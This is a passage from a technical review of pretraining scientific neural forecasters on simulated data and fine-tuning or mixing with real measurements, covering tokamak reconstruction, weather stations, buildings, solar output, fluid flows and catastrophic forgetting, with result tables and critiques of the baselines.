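He and colleagues varied the amount of real data and the kind of test at the same time. A tokamak confines a hot, electrically charged gas, called a plasma, in a ring-shaped magnetic field. Operators cannot measure the field inside the plasma directly, so a program called EFIT searches for a field that balances the plasma's pressure and matches the readings of the sensors around it. This takes between 0.1 and 2 seconds per instant. The neural network does it in about 0.04 milliseconds. It receives 69 numbers from one instant, including 46 magnetic probe signals and 11 coil currents, and returns the magnetic flux on a grid of 65 by 65 points.

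The task is reconstruction rather than forecasting, so the network does not have to learn how the plasma changes over time, and errors cannot build up as they do in a rollout. The study is still useful for forecasting because it carefully varies the real data.

He and colleagues started each simulation from a real instant in the archive of MAST, a British tokamak. They described the instant with six numbers for how pressure and current vary across the plasma and ten for the coil currents. They shifted these 16 numbers along the directions in which they vary together in the archive, by at most a tenth of a standard deviation in each direction. A solver then computed the magnetic field, and a second calculation computed what each sensor would register. After discarding solutions that failed to converge or broke physical constraints, they had 213,924 synthetic equilibria (steady states in which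 the magnetic forces balance the pressure), each paired with the real instant it came from.

The network trained on noise-free synthetic signals had the highest error on real discharges. Adding sensor noise to the training signals reduced the error, but every network trained only on simulation was still worse than one trained on all the real data.

He and colleagues evaluated fine-tuning on three test sets. The first is a random split, with test discharges from the same campaigns as the training discharges. The second focuses on plasma shapes that are rare or absent in the real training set, with a cross-section much more triangular in the lower half than in the upper. In the third, the real training data come from 2005 to 2010 and the test discharges from 2013. The table gives the normalized error in percent, first for training from scratch and then with pretraining, which on the random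 split used clean synthetic data. Each figure is an average over three random seeds, and the relative gain is in brackets.

| Share of real training data | Random split | Unseen shapes | Later campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.48 → 1.08 (+27.5%) | 5.38 → 2.29 (+57.6%) | 6.42 → 2.31 (+64.0%) |
| 5% | 1.11 → 0.97 (+12.0%) | 2.45 → 1.71 (+30.3%) | 3.80 → 2.33 (+38.6%) |
| 25% | 0.77 → 0.82 (−5.6%) | 2.07 → 1.72 (+16.9%) | 3.24 → 2.25 (+30.5%) |
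| 50% | 0.71 → 0.73 (−2.2%) | 2.03 → 1.67 (+17.7%) | 2.79 → 2.38 (+14.9%) |
| 100% | 0.66 → 0.69 (−4.1%) | 2.01 → 1.86 (+7.5%) | 2.49 → 2.20 (+11.4%) |

On the random split, pretraining helped only when real data were scarce (1% of the training set is about 58 discharges). With 25% or more of the training set, the pretrained network was slightly worse than the baseline, but the differences were close to the variation between seeds.

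Adding sensor noise to the synthetic data made little difference after fine-tuning. The two noisy datasets contained half and twice each sensor's typical noise. With 1% of the real data, the gains were 28.7% with the lower noise level, 22.6% with the higher one and 27.5% with clean data. With 5%, all three gains were between 10% and 12%. With 25% and 50%, all three variants did worse than the baseline, and with 100% the noisy ones matched it. The network apparently learned what sensor noise looks like from a few dozen real discharges, so a better observation model mattered much less than it did for simulation-only training.

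### Why the gain lasts longer on unfamiliar tests

On the two harder tests, pretraining helped at every amount of real data. For unseen shapes, the error of the model trained from scratch fell only from 2.07 to 2.01 when the real data grew from 25% to 100%. The extra discharges mostly had ordinary shapes, so they added little about the unusual ones. The synthetic equilibria cover a wider range of shapes than the real ones, and He and colleagues suggest this is why pretraining helped. The fan coefficient in the linear model of fine-tuning behaves the same way.

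The pretrained network's error on the later campaign stayed between 2.2 and 2.4, whether it was fine-tuned on 1% or 100% of the older real data. Its lead shrank because the baseline improved with more data. The remaining error probably comes from changes in the machine, its sensors and its operation between 2010 and 2013, which are missing from both the old measurements and the simulations based on them.

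When the pretrained network is fine-tuned on all the real data, its gain on unseen shapes is uncertain, because its error varied by 0.27 between seeds, more than the average gain of 0.15. The gain on the later campaign is clearer, at 0.29 with a variation between seeds of 0.13 to 0.17.

The river study included similar tests, with less consistent results. Jia, Zwart and colleagues trained on segments with high flow and tested on segments with low flow. Pretraining cut the error of the network that links river segments by 45%, from 4.07 to 2.23 cubic metres per second, but made almost no difference when the same network trained on all segments. For the ordinary recurrent network, pretraining raised the error on low-flow segments from 3.01 to 3.28, though both figures varied by about 0.5 between runs. Unlike the recurrent network, the linked network also learned during pretraining to reproduce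 the simulator's intermediate quantities, such as groundwater flow and surface runoff, as well as its final output.

The second test left summers out of the real training data and then tested on summers. Pretraining lowered the ordinary network's temperature error by 10%, compared with 13% when the training data included summers. Pretraining therefore does not necessarily help more when the real training data lack the test conditions. The simulated data must cover those conditions, and the network must retain what it learned from them through fine-tuning.

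### What the tokamak figures leave out

Three features of the tokamak study probably make pretraining look better than it would at a new machine.

The synthetic data were not reduced along with the real data. At the 1% setting, the baseline had about 60 labelled discharges, while the pretrained network had the same 60 plus synthetic equilibria derived from all of the roughly 6,000 discharges in the training set. Each synthetic equilibrium is a slightly altered copy of a real EFIT reconstruction, so the pretrained network received information from labels that the baseline never had. A laboratory with only 60 reconstructed discharges could not produce this dataset. The later-campaign test therefore does not show that 1% of the real data plus simulation beats 100% of the real data, although the errors are 2.31 and 2.49 respectively, because the simulations required the other 99%. Pretraining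 only on equilibria derived from the same 1% would be a fairer test. The results at 100% do not have this problem, because both networks then draw on the same discharges.

Nobody can measure the whole field, so He and colleagues score the network against EFIT, a physics program that solves the same force-balance equation as their simulator. The test therefore cannot detect errors caused by anything that equation leaves out, and structural error plays a much smaller part here than in RealPDEBench, where a camera recorded the real flow. In one independent check, the total current implied by the predicted field agreed closely with the current that a separate sensor measured.

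Finally, the test includes only instants that the simulator could handle. The solver converged for 476,954 instants, but only 213,928 passed the physical checks, which included a comparison with the general layout of the field in EFIT. When a simulation failed, He et al. also dropped the real data for that instant. Those instants may well be the ones where simulated data would have helped least.

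### Weather stations: too little real data, and too much

Hydrologists and fusion researchers found the largest gains with the least real data. *Sim2Real for Environmental Neural Processes* found a different pattern when real data was scarcest. The researchers used readings from weather stations in Germany to predict the air temperature at the same moment in places without a station, so the task, like the tokamak one, was not forecasting. They pretrained on ERA5, whose grid points are about 25 km apart, then fine-tuned on readings from 20, 100 or 500 real stations at between 16 and 10,000 moments. They tested on 53 other stations.

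With 500 stations, the fine-tuned network was clearly better than one trained only on ERA5, even with just 16 moments of real data. It was also better than one trained only on station data until there were 10,000 moments, when the two were about equal. With 100 stations, fine-tuning helped slightly, and only with about 400 moments or more. With 20 stations, it did not help at any number of moments tested.

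This is because the 500 stations add spatial detail that ERA5 lacks. The closest pairs are about 4 km apart, so they record differences between neighbouring places that the ERA5 grid is too coarse to represent. Twenty stations spread over Germany are much further apart than the grid points, so they add hardly any spatial detail that the network had not already learned from ERA5, even with 10,000 readings. Similarly, a plant that adds another year of readings under the same operating conditions gets a larger dataset but little new information for fine-tuning.

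Fine-tuning on densely spaced stations also corrected the network's error margins. ERA5 temperatures are smoother than real ones because each grid value represents a large area, so the network trained only on ERA5 gave error margins that were too narrow near stations. After fine-tuning on 500 stations, it gave wider margins where neighbouring stations' readings differed.

The researchers also tried partial fine-tuning, which freezes the pretrained network and adjusts only 3,284 scaling and shifting factors, out of 3.8 million parameters. On the German stations it did much worse than full fine-tuning. To find out why, they ran the same comparison on artificial curves. Partial fine-tuning was better when the "real" curves differed from the simulated ones only in their noise level. Full fine-tuning was much better when the real curves varied over much shorter distances, probably because the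 frozen layers had learned only coarse patterns. So how much of the network it is best to update depends on the kind of distribution shift as well as on the amount of real data.

These results are noisy because the researchers trained only one model for each combination of stations and moments. Their validation stations also did not represent the test stations well, so training sometimes stopped at a poor point.

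### A building with eleven days of data

In *Transfer learning for cross-building forecasting of building energy and indoor air temperature*, Dou and Zhang (2025) forecast sensor readings from a large commercial building in Montreal over the next 12 hours, in 15-minute steps. The simulated data came from a standard model of a large office in Rochester, Minnesota, run in EnergyPlus, a widely used building simulator. The researchers did not try to match the two buildings. The simulated office used more than twice as much power on average as the real building, and lighting and other equipment accounted for 68% of its use, compared with 17% in the real building.

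Three small networks were pretrained on three simulated summer months and fine-tuned on 8 to 11 days of July measurements. One was a feed-forward network, which processes the whole input at once, and the other two were recurrent networks, an LSTM and a GRU. The test period ran from late July to the end of August. The table shows the RMSE for total building power as a percentage of the average power.

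| Network | Real data | From scratch | Simulation only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 8 days | 27 | 29 | 17 |
| LSTM | 11 days | 19 | 30 | 16 |
| GRU | 8 days | 28 | 24 | 18 |
| GRU | 11 days | 25 | 24 | 15 |
| Feed-forward | 8 days | 18 | 19 | 16 |
| Feed-forward | 11 days | 16 | 19 | 14 |

Fine-tuning gave the lowest error in every row, and also for the power of the heating, ventilation and cooling system. The gain depended heavily on the network, averaging 37% over the four training periods for the GRU, 29% for the LSTM and 11% for the feed-forward network. With three more days of real data, the LSTM's gain fell from 36% to 18% and the GRU's rose from 34% to 41%, but three days is too small a change to establish a trend in either direction.

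The large gains come partly from weak baselines. Over July and August, the building's power had a standard deviation of 28% of its average, so a forecast that always gave the average would score about 28. With 8 days of data, the from-scratch LSTM and GRU scored 27 and 28, so they had learned almost nothing. The from-scratch feed-forward network scored 18, about as good as the fine-tuned LSTM and GRU. An engineer who chose the best network for the available data would gain 10 to 12% from pretraining, not 35%. Dou and Zhang's 36 cases include no simple reference forecast, such as repeating the previous day's readings, which might do well in a building with a regular daily schedule.

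Pretraining hardly improved the indoor temperature forecasts. The temperature had a standard deviation of only 0.26 °C, so there was little variation to predict. Networks trained from scratch had errors of 0.20 to 0.27 °C, and fine-tuned networks had errors of 0.18 to 0.30 °C. For the LSTM with 9 days of data, pretraining raised the error from 0.27 to 0.30 °C. Networks trained only on simulation had errors of 0.33 to 0.41 °C, which is worse than forecasting the average temperature.

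### A solar plant with 278 days of data

In *Simulation-Based Photovoltaic Production Data for Training Data-Driven PV Power Forecasting Models*, Gallo, Castangia and colleagues (2026) trained one network on simulated power and another on measured power, without fine-tuning either. Both networks forecast the next day's output of an 11 kW plant in northern Italy from maps of predicted sunlight and temperature.

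They simulated the plant's past output by entering the panels' specifications and readings from a weather station 11 km away into pvlib, an open-source solar simulator. This gave 1,394 usable training days, compared with 278 days of real measurements. They tested both networks on the same 75 real days, spread over four months of 2025.

| Test month | Trained on simulated power, RMSE (W) | Trained on measured power, RMSE (W) |
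|---|---|---|
| April | 926 | 873 |
| July | 1,068 | 1,930 |
| September | 1,084 | 1,138 |
| December | 501 | 498 |
| All four | 933 | 1,270 |

Overall, the simulation-trained network had a 27% lower error than the network trained on real data, but almost all of the advantage came from July. It was 5% better in September, the two were equal in December, and the real-data network was 6% better in April. In July the real-data network had an average bias of 874 W, which suggests that its 278 days of training data included too few sunny summer days, whereas the simulated set covered more than four years. Gallo and colleagues do not report how much results varied between repeated runs, so the small differences in the other months could be chance.

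Simulation-only training worked much better here than in RealPDEBench, partly because only the targets were simulated. The network's inputs were real weather forecasts in both training and testing. The simulated targets were also fairly accurate, with an RMSE of 644 W against measured power, well below the day-ahead forecast's error of 933 W. Much of the forecast error probably comes from the weather predictions, and better power measurements would not remove it.

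Gallo and colleagues leave combining simulated and real data to future work. The 278 measured days were enough to match or beat the simulator in April and December, so fine-tuning on them might improve forecasts for those months, though it could also overwrite what the network had learned about July.

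## How fine-tuning can lose or block what simulation taught

The same simulated and real data can produce a large gain, no gain or a loss, depending on how researchers scale the inputs and which weights they fine-tune. When pretraining makes no difference, the cause may therefore be the training procedure rather than the simulator.

### Adapting Walrus to a measured flow

Mian and colleagues ran into this problem with Walrus, the 1.3-billion-parameter network that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues used to forecast the mixing of two fluids. It was pretrained only on simulations, which covered 19 physical systems but not flow around a cylinder. Mian and colleagues fine-tuned it first on simulated flow around a cylinder and then on camera measurements of the same flow, both from RealPDEBench. In this flow, vortices break off from alternate sides of the cylinder at a frequency that rises roughly with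 the flow speed. A good forecast has to keep them moving downstream for many steps. To make the two sources easier to compare, Mian and colleagues put all frames on the same grid and used only the two velocity components found in both.

Walrus takes the most recent frames and predicts how the next frame will differ from the last one. Because velocities, pressures and densities differ in size by orders of magnitude, the program rescales what goes into the network *f* and what comes out:

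$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = x_t + \sigma_\Delta \, f\!\left(\frac{\text{recent frames}}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here σ is the root mean square of the values in a channel, and σ_Δ is the root mean square of the changes between frames. Walrus normally computes both from the input window. Computing them once over the whole dataset instead preserves the difference between a fast flow and a slow one.

Fine-tuning on real data succeeded or failed depending on the scaling. After 40 epochs of 200 updates each, the network with the original own-window scaling had not learned the flow. Between steps 30 and 60 of the rollout, its velocity field barely changed and contained no visible vortices. With dataset-wide scaling, the network learned the vortices, and its rollout error fell to 0.318 after 100 epochs, where 1 is the error from always forecasting the average. Researchers who kept the original scaling would have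 concluded that Walrus could not learn this flow from either simulations or measurements.

### Why the forecasts froze

Mian and colleagues suggest that the window's statistics shrink during a rollout as predictions replace measured frames. If a predicted change is slightly too small, the next σ_Δ is also smaller, which makes the next predicted change smaller still.

Suppose the network's output is always 10% too small, and σ_Δ depends only on the latest change. The predicted changes shrink to 12% of their proper size after 20 steps and 0.2% after 60. Computing σ_Δ over several frames slows this decay but does not stop it. With a fixed, dataset-wide σ_Δ, the changes stay at 90% of their proper size.

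Camera noise could start the decay. A network that minimizes squared error leaves out any change it cannot predict. If noise accounts for a fifth of the variance in the measured changes, the changes in the best possible forecast are only √0.8, or 0.89, times as large as the measured ones. Training would not correct this, because Walrus trains on one step at a time from true frames, so the window never contains the model's own shrunken predictions. This explanation is a hypothesis, which could be tested directly by holding σ_Δ at its value from the measured starting frames throughout the rollout and checking whether the vortices keep moving.

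Own-window scaling can still be a good choice. In *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026) compared it with dataset-wide scaling on electricity, solar and traffic records, using sites and dates missing from the training data. For forecasting 24 steps of electricity use, own-window scaling cut the mean squared error from 23.55 to 0.93, because consumption varies widely between customers. On traffic data, dataset-wide scaling was better, with an error of 6.51 against 7.30. Their network outputs the whole horizon at once, so its scale always comes from real readings and cannot decay. They also warn that own-window scaling discards the level and size of the readings, information that may help the forecast. In the cylinder flow, for example, the size of the velocities is a clue to how often vortices form.

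### What the simulated stage added

To measure the value of the simulated cylinder runs, Mian and colleagues trained two copies of Walrus on the real flow with identical settings. Only one had first been trained on the simulated runs. The table gives each copy's error over a 64-step rollout on held-out real runs.

| Epochs on real data | Without simulated stage | With simulated stage |
|---|---|---|
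| 0 | 3.902 | 0.765 |
| 20 | 0.484 | 0.371 |
| 40 | 0.471 | 0.358 |
| 60 | 0.517 | 0.338 |
| 80 | 0.441 | 0.344 |
| 100 | 0.350 | 0.318 |

Before any training on real data, the version with the simulated stage forecast somewhat better than the average, while the version without it forecast far worse. After 100 epochs, the gain from the simulated stage was 9%. That figure is uncertain because each version was trained only once, and the error of the version without the simulated stage moved by up to 0.09 between checkpoints and was still falling quickly at the end. The stronger evidence is that the version with the simulated stage was ahead at every checkpoint. Both versions started from weights pretrained on other simulations, so neither is a from-scratch baseline, and the comparison isolates only the value of simulating the right system.

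The gain at 100 epochs depends almost entirely on how far ahead the network forecasts:

| Rollout steps | Without simulated stage | With simulated stage |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| Second step | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 2 to 8 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| 8 to 22 | 0.242 | 0.232 |
| 22 to 64 | 0.428 | 0.383 |

More than 90% of the total gain comes from the last window. Comparing only one-step errors would have shown no benefit from the simulations.

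A bound in *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026) shows how equal one-step errors can lead to different rollouts. Let ε be the largest error the network makes in one step from a true state, and let *L* be the most by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. The error after the next step is at most ε plus *L* times the error already present. Starting from a perfect state, the error after *n* steps is therefore at most

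$$E_n \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n - 1}{L - 1} \qquad (L \neq 1)$$

With ε = 0.001, the limit after 60 steps is 0.11 for *L* = 1.02 and 0.35 for *L* = 1.05. The simulated stage may have made Walrus less sensitive to its own earlier errors, which would lower *L* without changing ε. Mian and colleagues did not measure this sensitivity.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Training a network on new data can destroy abilities it gained from earlier data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Rautela and colleagues explain how it arises during fine-tuning. Let *g*_real and *g*_sim be the gradients of the error on real and simulated data. One small update with step size η moves the weights by −η*g*_real, which changes the simulated error by approximately

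$$-\eta\, g_{sim}\cdot g_{real}$$

If the gradients of the real-data error and the simulated-data error point in conflicting directions, their dot product is negative, and a small fine-tuning step that reduces the real-data error increases the simulated-data error. The fine-tuning loss includes no simulated data, so it does not correct this increase.

Walrus began to forget its pretraining during the simulated stage. Mian and colleagues tested it on ten of its pretraining datasets after 20 epochs on simulated cylinder flow. Its one-step error rose 35-fold on one wave dataset, but only from 0.0011 to 0.037. On sound waves in a maze, it rose tenfold, from 0.039 to 0.405, a much larger loss of accuracy in absolute terms. On a magnetised fluid, it rose by only 7%.

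The losses were largest on datasets that change a lot from frame to frame and produce activity inside the network similar to that for cylinder flow. These two properties, measured before fine-tuning, together accounted for 82% of the variation in the losses on a logarithmic scale. That figure is probably too high, because it comes from only ten datasets, and Mian and colleagues used the same ten to choose the layer at which they measured similarity.

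Then, during the real stage, the model lost much of what it had learned in the simulated stage. Its rollout error on simulated cylinder flow rose from 0.045 to 0.377, with most of the increase within 20 epochs, while its error on the real flow fell from 0.447 to 0.198. These figures are RMSE divided by the root-mean-square velocity, so they are not comparable with the 0.318 above.

Replay is a simple remedy that mixes some of the old data into the new training set. With 1% simulated data in the real-data training stage, the final error on simulated cylinder flow was below 0.13 instead of 0.377. With more than 60%, it was lower than before that stage began. Mian and colleagues report that the network still adapted to the measured flow, but they do not tabulate its real-data error for each replay fraction. Their replay results therefore show that the network can keep its skill on simulated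 flow, but give little evidence on whether keeping it improves real forecasts.

### When forgetting matters for real forecasts

A higher error on simulated data can be a sign that fine-tuning is working. In the earlier example of the tank with a heater, the same readings are followed by different values in the simulator and in reality, so a network that learns to forecast the real tank correctly has to get the simulated one wrong.

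Rautela and colleagues measured error on simulated and real data for two sizes of network on four RealPDEBench water flows. Fine-tuning on real data raised the RMSE on simulated data by 151% to 609% compared with training on simulation alone. Yet in six of the eight cases, the fine-tuned network had the lowest RMSE on real data of all the training designs, 9% to 50% below that of a network trained only on real data.

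Forgetting is harmful when the forecaster still needs something that the real training data cannot teach. The clearest example is pressure, which the laboratory did not measure. After Rautela and colleagues fine-tuned their networks on velocities, the relative error on simulated pressure was 0.87 to 0.98 for three of the four flows. Forecasting zero everywhere gives an error of 1. Networks that continued to train on simulated runs had errors of 0.11 to 0.45. For an engineer who wanted pressure forecasts, fine-tuning would have removed the main benefit of the simulator. Networks can also forget operating conditions that appear in the simulations but not in the real record.

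Fine-tuning can also damage forecasts of the measured quantities themselves. In *PhysGuard*, Zhou, Fang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four kinds of simulation-trained network on measured flows. For the convolutional network CNO on the fixed cylinder, fine-tuning cut the RMSE on real data from 0.072 to 0.050. But the network lost some of what it had correctly learned from simulation, as its error in the large-scale, slowly varying part of the flow rose from 0.0138 to 0.0159.

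Their remedy is to find the directions in weight space to which the simulated error is most sensitive and to block updates along them. If the columns of a matrix *U* are those directions, each update uses

$$g - U U^{\mathsf T} g$$

in place of the real-data gradient *g*. On the fixed cylinder this lowered the real RMSE by 5% to 20% compared with ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the network, and CNO's large-scale error fell to 0.0115. On the motor-driven cylinder, where the simulated and real flows are closer, it made almost no difference. A penalty on moving any weight away from its pretrained value was less reliable, and for one network on the driven cylinder it raised the error by 19%. These results show that ordinary fine-tuning can discard useful knowledge, at least when the distribution shift is large.

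### Freezing part of the network

Another way to prevent forgetting is to freeze some of the weights, but this can stop the model from adapting. Güemes-Palau, Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Simulated and Real Network Data Using Transfer Learning*, give a clear example from computer networks. They predicted the average delay of data packets, pretraining on about 3,100 simulated scenarios and fine-tuning on 30 to 38 real ones. Their model has a block that encodes the inputs, a middle block that computes how traffic flows and routers affect each other, and an output block. The table gives the error divided by that of a model trained only on real data, so values below 1 are improvements.

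| Fine-tuning method | Steady traffic | Bursty traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the first two blocks, fine-tune the output | 0.557 | 0.997 |
| Freeze the first two blocks, restart the output from random weights | 1.056 | 1.333 |
| Freeze only the encoder | 0.273 | 0.448 |
| Fine-tune everything | 0.283 | 0.434 |
| Freeze each block automatically once its gradients become small | 0.131 | 0.197 |

With bursty traffic, the same simulator and the same real data gave a 33% loss, no gain or an 80% gain, depending on how the model was fine-tuned. Unfreezing the middle block alone changed the result from no gain to a 55% gain. As on the lake, gains were possible despite a poor score before fine-tuning, when the simulation-trained model had 18 times the error of the model trained only on real data. The best scores are probably partly due to luck, because Güemes-Palau and colleagues tried 11 methods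 on test sets of only four or five real scenarios.

Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation Distillation*, applied selective freezing to robots. Their model has an encoder that turns camera images and joint readings into a compact state, a dynamics part that predicts how the state changes after an action, and parts that estimate how good each predicted future is. They trained all the parts in simulation, then updated only the dynamics part on real data. The frozen encoder converts each new real observation into the state that the dynamics part learns to predict.

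Levy and colleagues fine-tuned only part of their model on real data, reasoning that a simulator can be wrong about friction but right about what the robot should achieve. On a slippery slope, fine-tuning cut the prediction error on a held-out real run from 0.076 to 0.019. The model had predicted that the robot's foot would grip, but after fine-tuning it correctly predicted the slip. Across the four tasks, 15 to 30 minutes of real data were enough for large improvements. When they also unfroze the encoder, performance collapsed, because the parts that were still frozen received states unlike any they had been trained on.

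Much of that collapse is specific to control. A sensor forecaster has no frozen parts that evaluate its predictions, so updating its encoder is less risky. Freezing also assumes that the simulator's errors do not harm the frozen parts. If a real thermometer lags and the simulated one does not, an encoder that cannot change may misread every window. Levy and colleagues varied the simulated images widely in training so that the encoder would work on real ones. They add that the frozen parts can limit later improvement and that the method needs simulations with broad coverage.

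In *Graph Neural ODE Digital Twins for Control-Oriented Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Forecasting* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned every part of a network that forecasts temperatures in a reactor test facility, but at different learning rates. They gave the layers that pass information between locations the lowest rate, 0.00005, and the part that advances the temperatures in time a higher one, because they expected the simulator to be wrong about insulation, heat losses and sensor response times, which all affect how quickly the readings change. They warn that a high learning rate throughout would make the network memorize the few measured temperature curves.

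## Adding simulated data to the real training set

Augmentation keeps simulated examples in the training set until the last update, which prevents the forgetting that fine-tuning can cause. But it also means the simulator's errors affect the forecasts no matter how long training lasts.

### How the mixture works

To train on both sources, a researcher prepares the simulated windows in the same way as the real ones, then fills each batch by drawing a real window with probability α and a simulated one otherwise. Each update reduces the forecast error on the whole batch, whichever source a window came from. Over many batches, this procedure minimizes

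$$L = \alpha\,L_{real} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{sim}$$

The designs of Cazaux et al. and Rautela et al. both fit this form. Adding *r* synthetic series for every real one gives α = 1/(1 + *r*), and equal weighting gives α = 0.5. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal et al., 2025) calls the ratio that results from pooling the two datasets without reweighting the natural mixing ratio. With 10 real windows and 2,000 simulated ones, the natural α is 0.5%, and only about one in seven batches of 32 contains a real window. Raising α to 0.5 fixes this, but each real window then appears 200 times as often as each simulated one, so the network may memorize the real windows.

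The loss determines what a flexible network will learn. Let m_real(*x*) be the average next reading after window *x* in reality and m_sim(*x*) the average in the simulator. The forecast with the lowest mixed loss is

$$f^*(x) = \frac{\alpha\,p_{real}(x)\,m_{real}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p_{sim}(x)\,m_{sim}(x)}{\alpha\,p_{real}(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p_{sim}(x)}$$

In the earlier example with the heated tank, readings of 60, 56 and 52.4 °C are followed by 50 °C in the real tank and 49.2 °C in the simulator. If this window is equally common in both sources and α is 0.1, the forecast that minimizes the training loss is 49.28 °C, which is 0.72 °C too cold. More training or more simulated runs will not correct this error. Fine-tuning would move the forecast towards 50 °C.

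The formula also implies that mixing is harmless when a window occurs in only one source, simulated or real, because the network then learns that source's continuation. The network compromises when windows from the two sources look alike but continue differently. A small network may have to compromise on other windows too, because it cannot fit both sources at once.

The best α depends on the noise in the real data and the simulator's bias, as in the tank calculation. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) similarly compares the mixing share to the strength of a prior in Bayesian statistics. It trains an economic forecaster on batches with 10% real data and 90% data generated by a theoretical model of the economy.

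### Mixing against fine-tuning on four water flows

Rautela and colleagues also included an equal mixture of simulated and real data in their comparison of training designs on the RealPDEBench water flows. Every design used 10,000 batches from each of its data sources. The table gives the RMSE on real test runs.

| Flow | Network | Real only | Simulation, then fine-tuning | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
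| Fixed cylinder | small | 0.0935 | 0.0955 | 0.0807 |
| | large | 0.0911 | 0.0925 | 0.0786 |
| Driven cylinder | small | 0.0236 | 0.0183 | 0.0276 |
| | large | 0.0193 | 0.0150 | 0.0203 |
| Vibrating cylinder | small | 0.0217 | 0.0197 | 0.0273 |
| | large | 0.0213 | 0.0180 | 0.0255 |
| Hydrofoil | small | 0.0225 | 0.0187 | 0.0235 |
| | large | 0.0481 | 0.0242 | 0.0250 |

In five of the eight cases, mixing gave an error 5% to 26% higher than real data alone. In the same five cases, fine-tuning lowered the error by 9% to 22%, so the simulated runs helped only when the network finished its training on real data.

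On the fixed cylinder, adding simulated data cut the RMSE by 14% but raised the relative L2 error by 27% for the small network and 21% for the large one. Fast flows dominate the RMSE on these runs, so the added data probably improved the forecasts of fast flows and worsened those of slow ones. Much of the 48% gain on the hydrofoil reflects a poor baseline, because the large network trained only on real data had twice the error of the small one.

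A mixed update can slow learning on the real data. For a small step of size η, it changes the real error by approximately

$$-\tfrac{\eta}{2}\big(\|g_{real}\|^2 + g_{sim}\cdot g_{real}\big)$$

where *g*_real and *g*_sim are the gradients from the analysis of forgetting. If they conflict, the second term cancels part of the progress. Rautela and colleagues did not measure how often this happened.

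The comparison is also somewhat unfair to mixing. Both designs processed the same number of batches from each source, but fine-tuning spread them over 20,000 updates and mixing over 10,000. Rautela and colleagues ran each design once and tried only equal weights, so they did not test whether a smaller weight on the simulated data would have removed the harm. They wanted a network that is accurate on both simulated and real flows, and mixing was clearly the best design for that.

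### 4,218 runs with statistical generators

Cazaux and colleagues ran a much larger test in May 2026, with 4,218 training runs across five architectures and seven standard benchmarks. The benchmarks cover electrical transformer temperatures, weather, electricity use and road traffic. They trained every network from random weights for ten epochs, forecast 96 or 336 steps ahead and repeated each setting with three random seeds.

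The added series came from four statistical generators, not physics simulators. Each produced one kind of series: seasonal cycles with a trend, series that switch between regimes, series with long memory, or quiet series with bursts of volatility. None of the generators models an electrical transformer or the atmosphere.

Adding synthetic series to the full real training set raised the error in 67% of trials. The table gives the average change in mean squared error when the synthetic set was as large as the real one.

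| Network | How it treats the channels | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| TimesNet | combines them | −2.3% |
| iTransformer | combines them | −1.6% |
| SegRNN | recurrent network | +6.2% |
| PatchTST | one at a time | +8.1% |
| DLinear | one at a time, with a linear model | +19.2% |

The median variation between seeds was only 0.4%, so the large losses are not noise. Cazaux and colleagues think the pattern arises because a network that combines channels can exploit the variety in a synthetic multichannel series, while one that handles each channel separately is affected only by the mismatch with real data.

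That explanation has a weakness, because the generators in these runs drew every channel independently, so the synthetic data contained no relationships between channels for a network to learn. The gains may instead come from regularization, or from the extra training, since ten epochs on twice as much data means twice as many updates. The linear model's large loss may arise because DLinear has to apply the same coefficients to synthetic-looking and real windows, while a flexible network can learn to treat them differently.

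Adding correlations between the synthetic channels reduced the harm. When 70% of the synthetic series had correlated channels, the average loss across all five networks fell from 9.1% to 6.5% on the transformer data and from 6.3% to 4.8% on the weather and electricity data.

The increase in error also depended on the generator. The seasonal generator raised the error by 10.5% on average, the long-memory one by 12.5%, and the other two by about 17%. The seasonal generator raised it least because it most resembled the benchmarks, which are mostly seasonal.

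#### Little real data

Cazaux and colleagues also trained with only 10% or 25% of the real windows, where extra data should help most. TimesNet trained on 10% of the Weather data plus synthetic series had an error of 0.2841, slightly below the 0.2850 it reached with all the real data. But this was one of the best cases. Across 16 combinations of dataset and reduced training set, adding synthetic series lowered TimesNet's error in four, iTransformer's in three, and the other networks' in fewer than two.

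The mixing weights may explain some of these failures. The number of synthetic series depended on the size of the full real set, even when only part of that set was used for training. With 10% of the real data, real windows made up between 5% and 17% of the training set, and with 25% they made up at most a third. Therefore, no experiment added a small amount of synthetic data to a small real set.

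#### Switching from synthetic to real

Cazaux and colleagues also changed the mixture during training. Gradually lowering the synthetic share to zero gave almost the same error as a fixed mixture, while switching abruptly to real data at the fifth epoch gave an error about 24% higher than the fixed mixture did.

The abrupt schedule resembles pretraining followed by fine-tuning, which lowered the error in many of the studies with physics simulators. However, the abrupt schedule left only five of the ten epochs for real data. Fine-tuning also usually restarts the optimizer and often uses a lower learning rate. The 24% loss is therefore evidence against switching halfway through a short run, but only weak evidence against pretraining in general.

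#### What carries over to physics simulators

A simulator of the right system should produce series much closer to the real ones than a generic seasonal generator does, and its channels are related because the same equations produce them. The 67% figure therefore does not estimate how often physics-simulated data would hurt forecasts. The findings about training should carry over better to simulated data. The same added data can help one architecture and harm another, and a large synthetic share can do harm even when real data are scarce.

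*Mix, Don't Pick* (2026), which pretrained general-purpose forecasters on real and statistically generated series, supports the point about architecture. One network, Moirai-Small, clearly improved over real data alone when 25% of the training windows were synthetic. Another had its lowest average error with equal shares of real and synthetic windows, but the difference was within the uncertainty on one of the two error measures.

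The forecasting-software company Nixtla got a more neutral result in *when synthetic helps*, where adding synthetic counterparts to between 3 and 30 monthly series lowered a forecaster's error about half the time over 20 seeds. An earlier version of the test had shown a large gain, but only because the baseline did not rescale series of different sizes and the synthetic data made up for this. The gain disappeared once the baseline rescaled the series.

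Nixtla also gives a small example of how much the resemblance matters, in which it forecast a single series of monthly airline passengers with a model trained only on synthetic series. The median error was 12.2 when the synthetic series had a yearly cycle, an upward trend and a similar level, and 22.2 when they were generic. A model trained on the real series had a median error of 16.3. With all ten seeds, training on the real series gave a higher error than the matched set and a lower error than the generic one.

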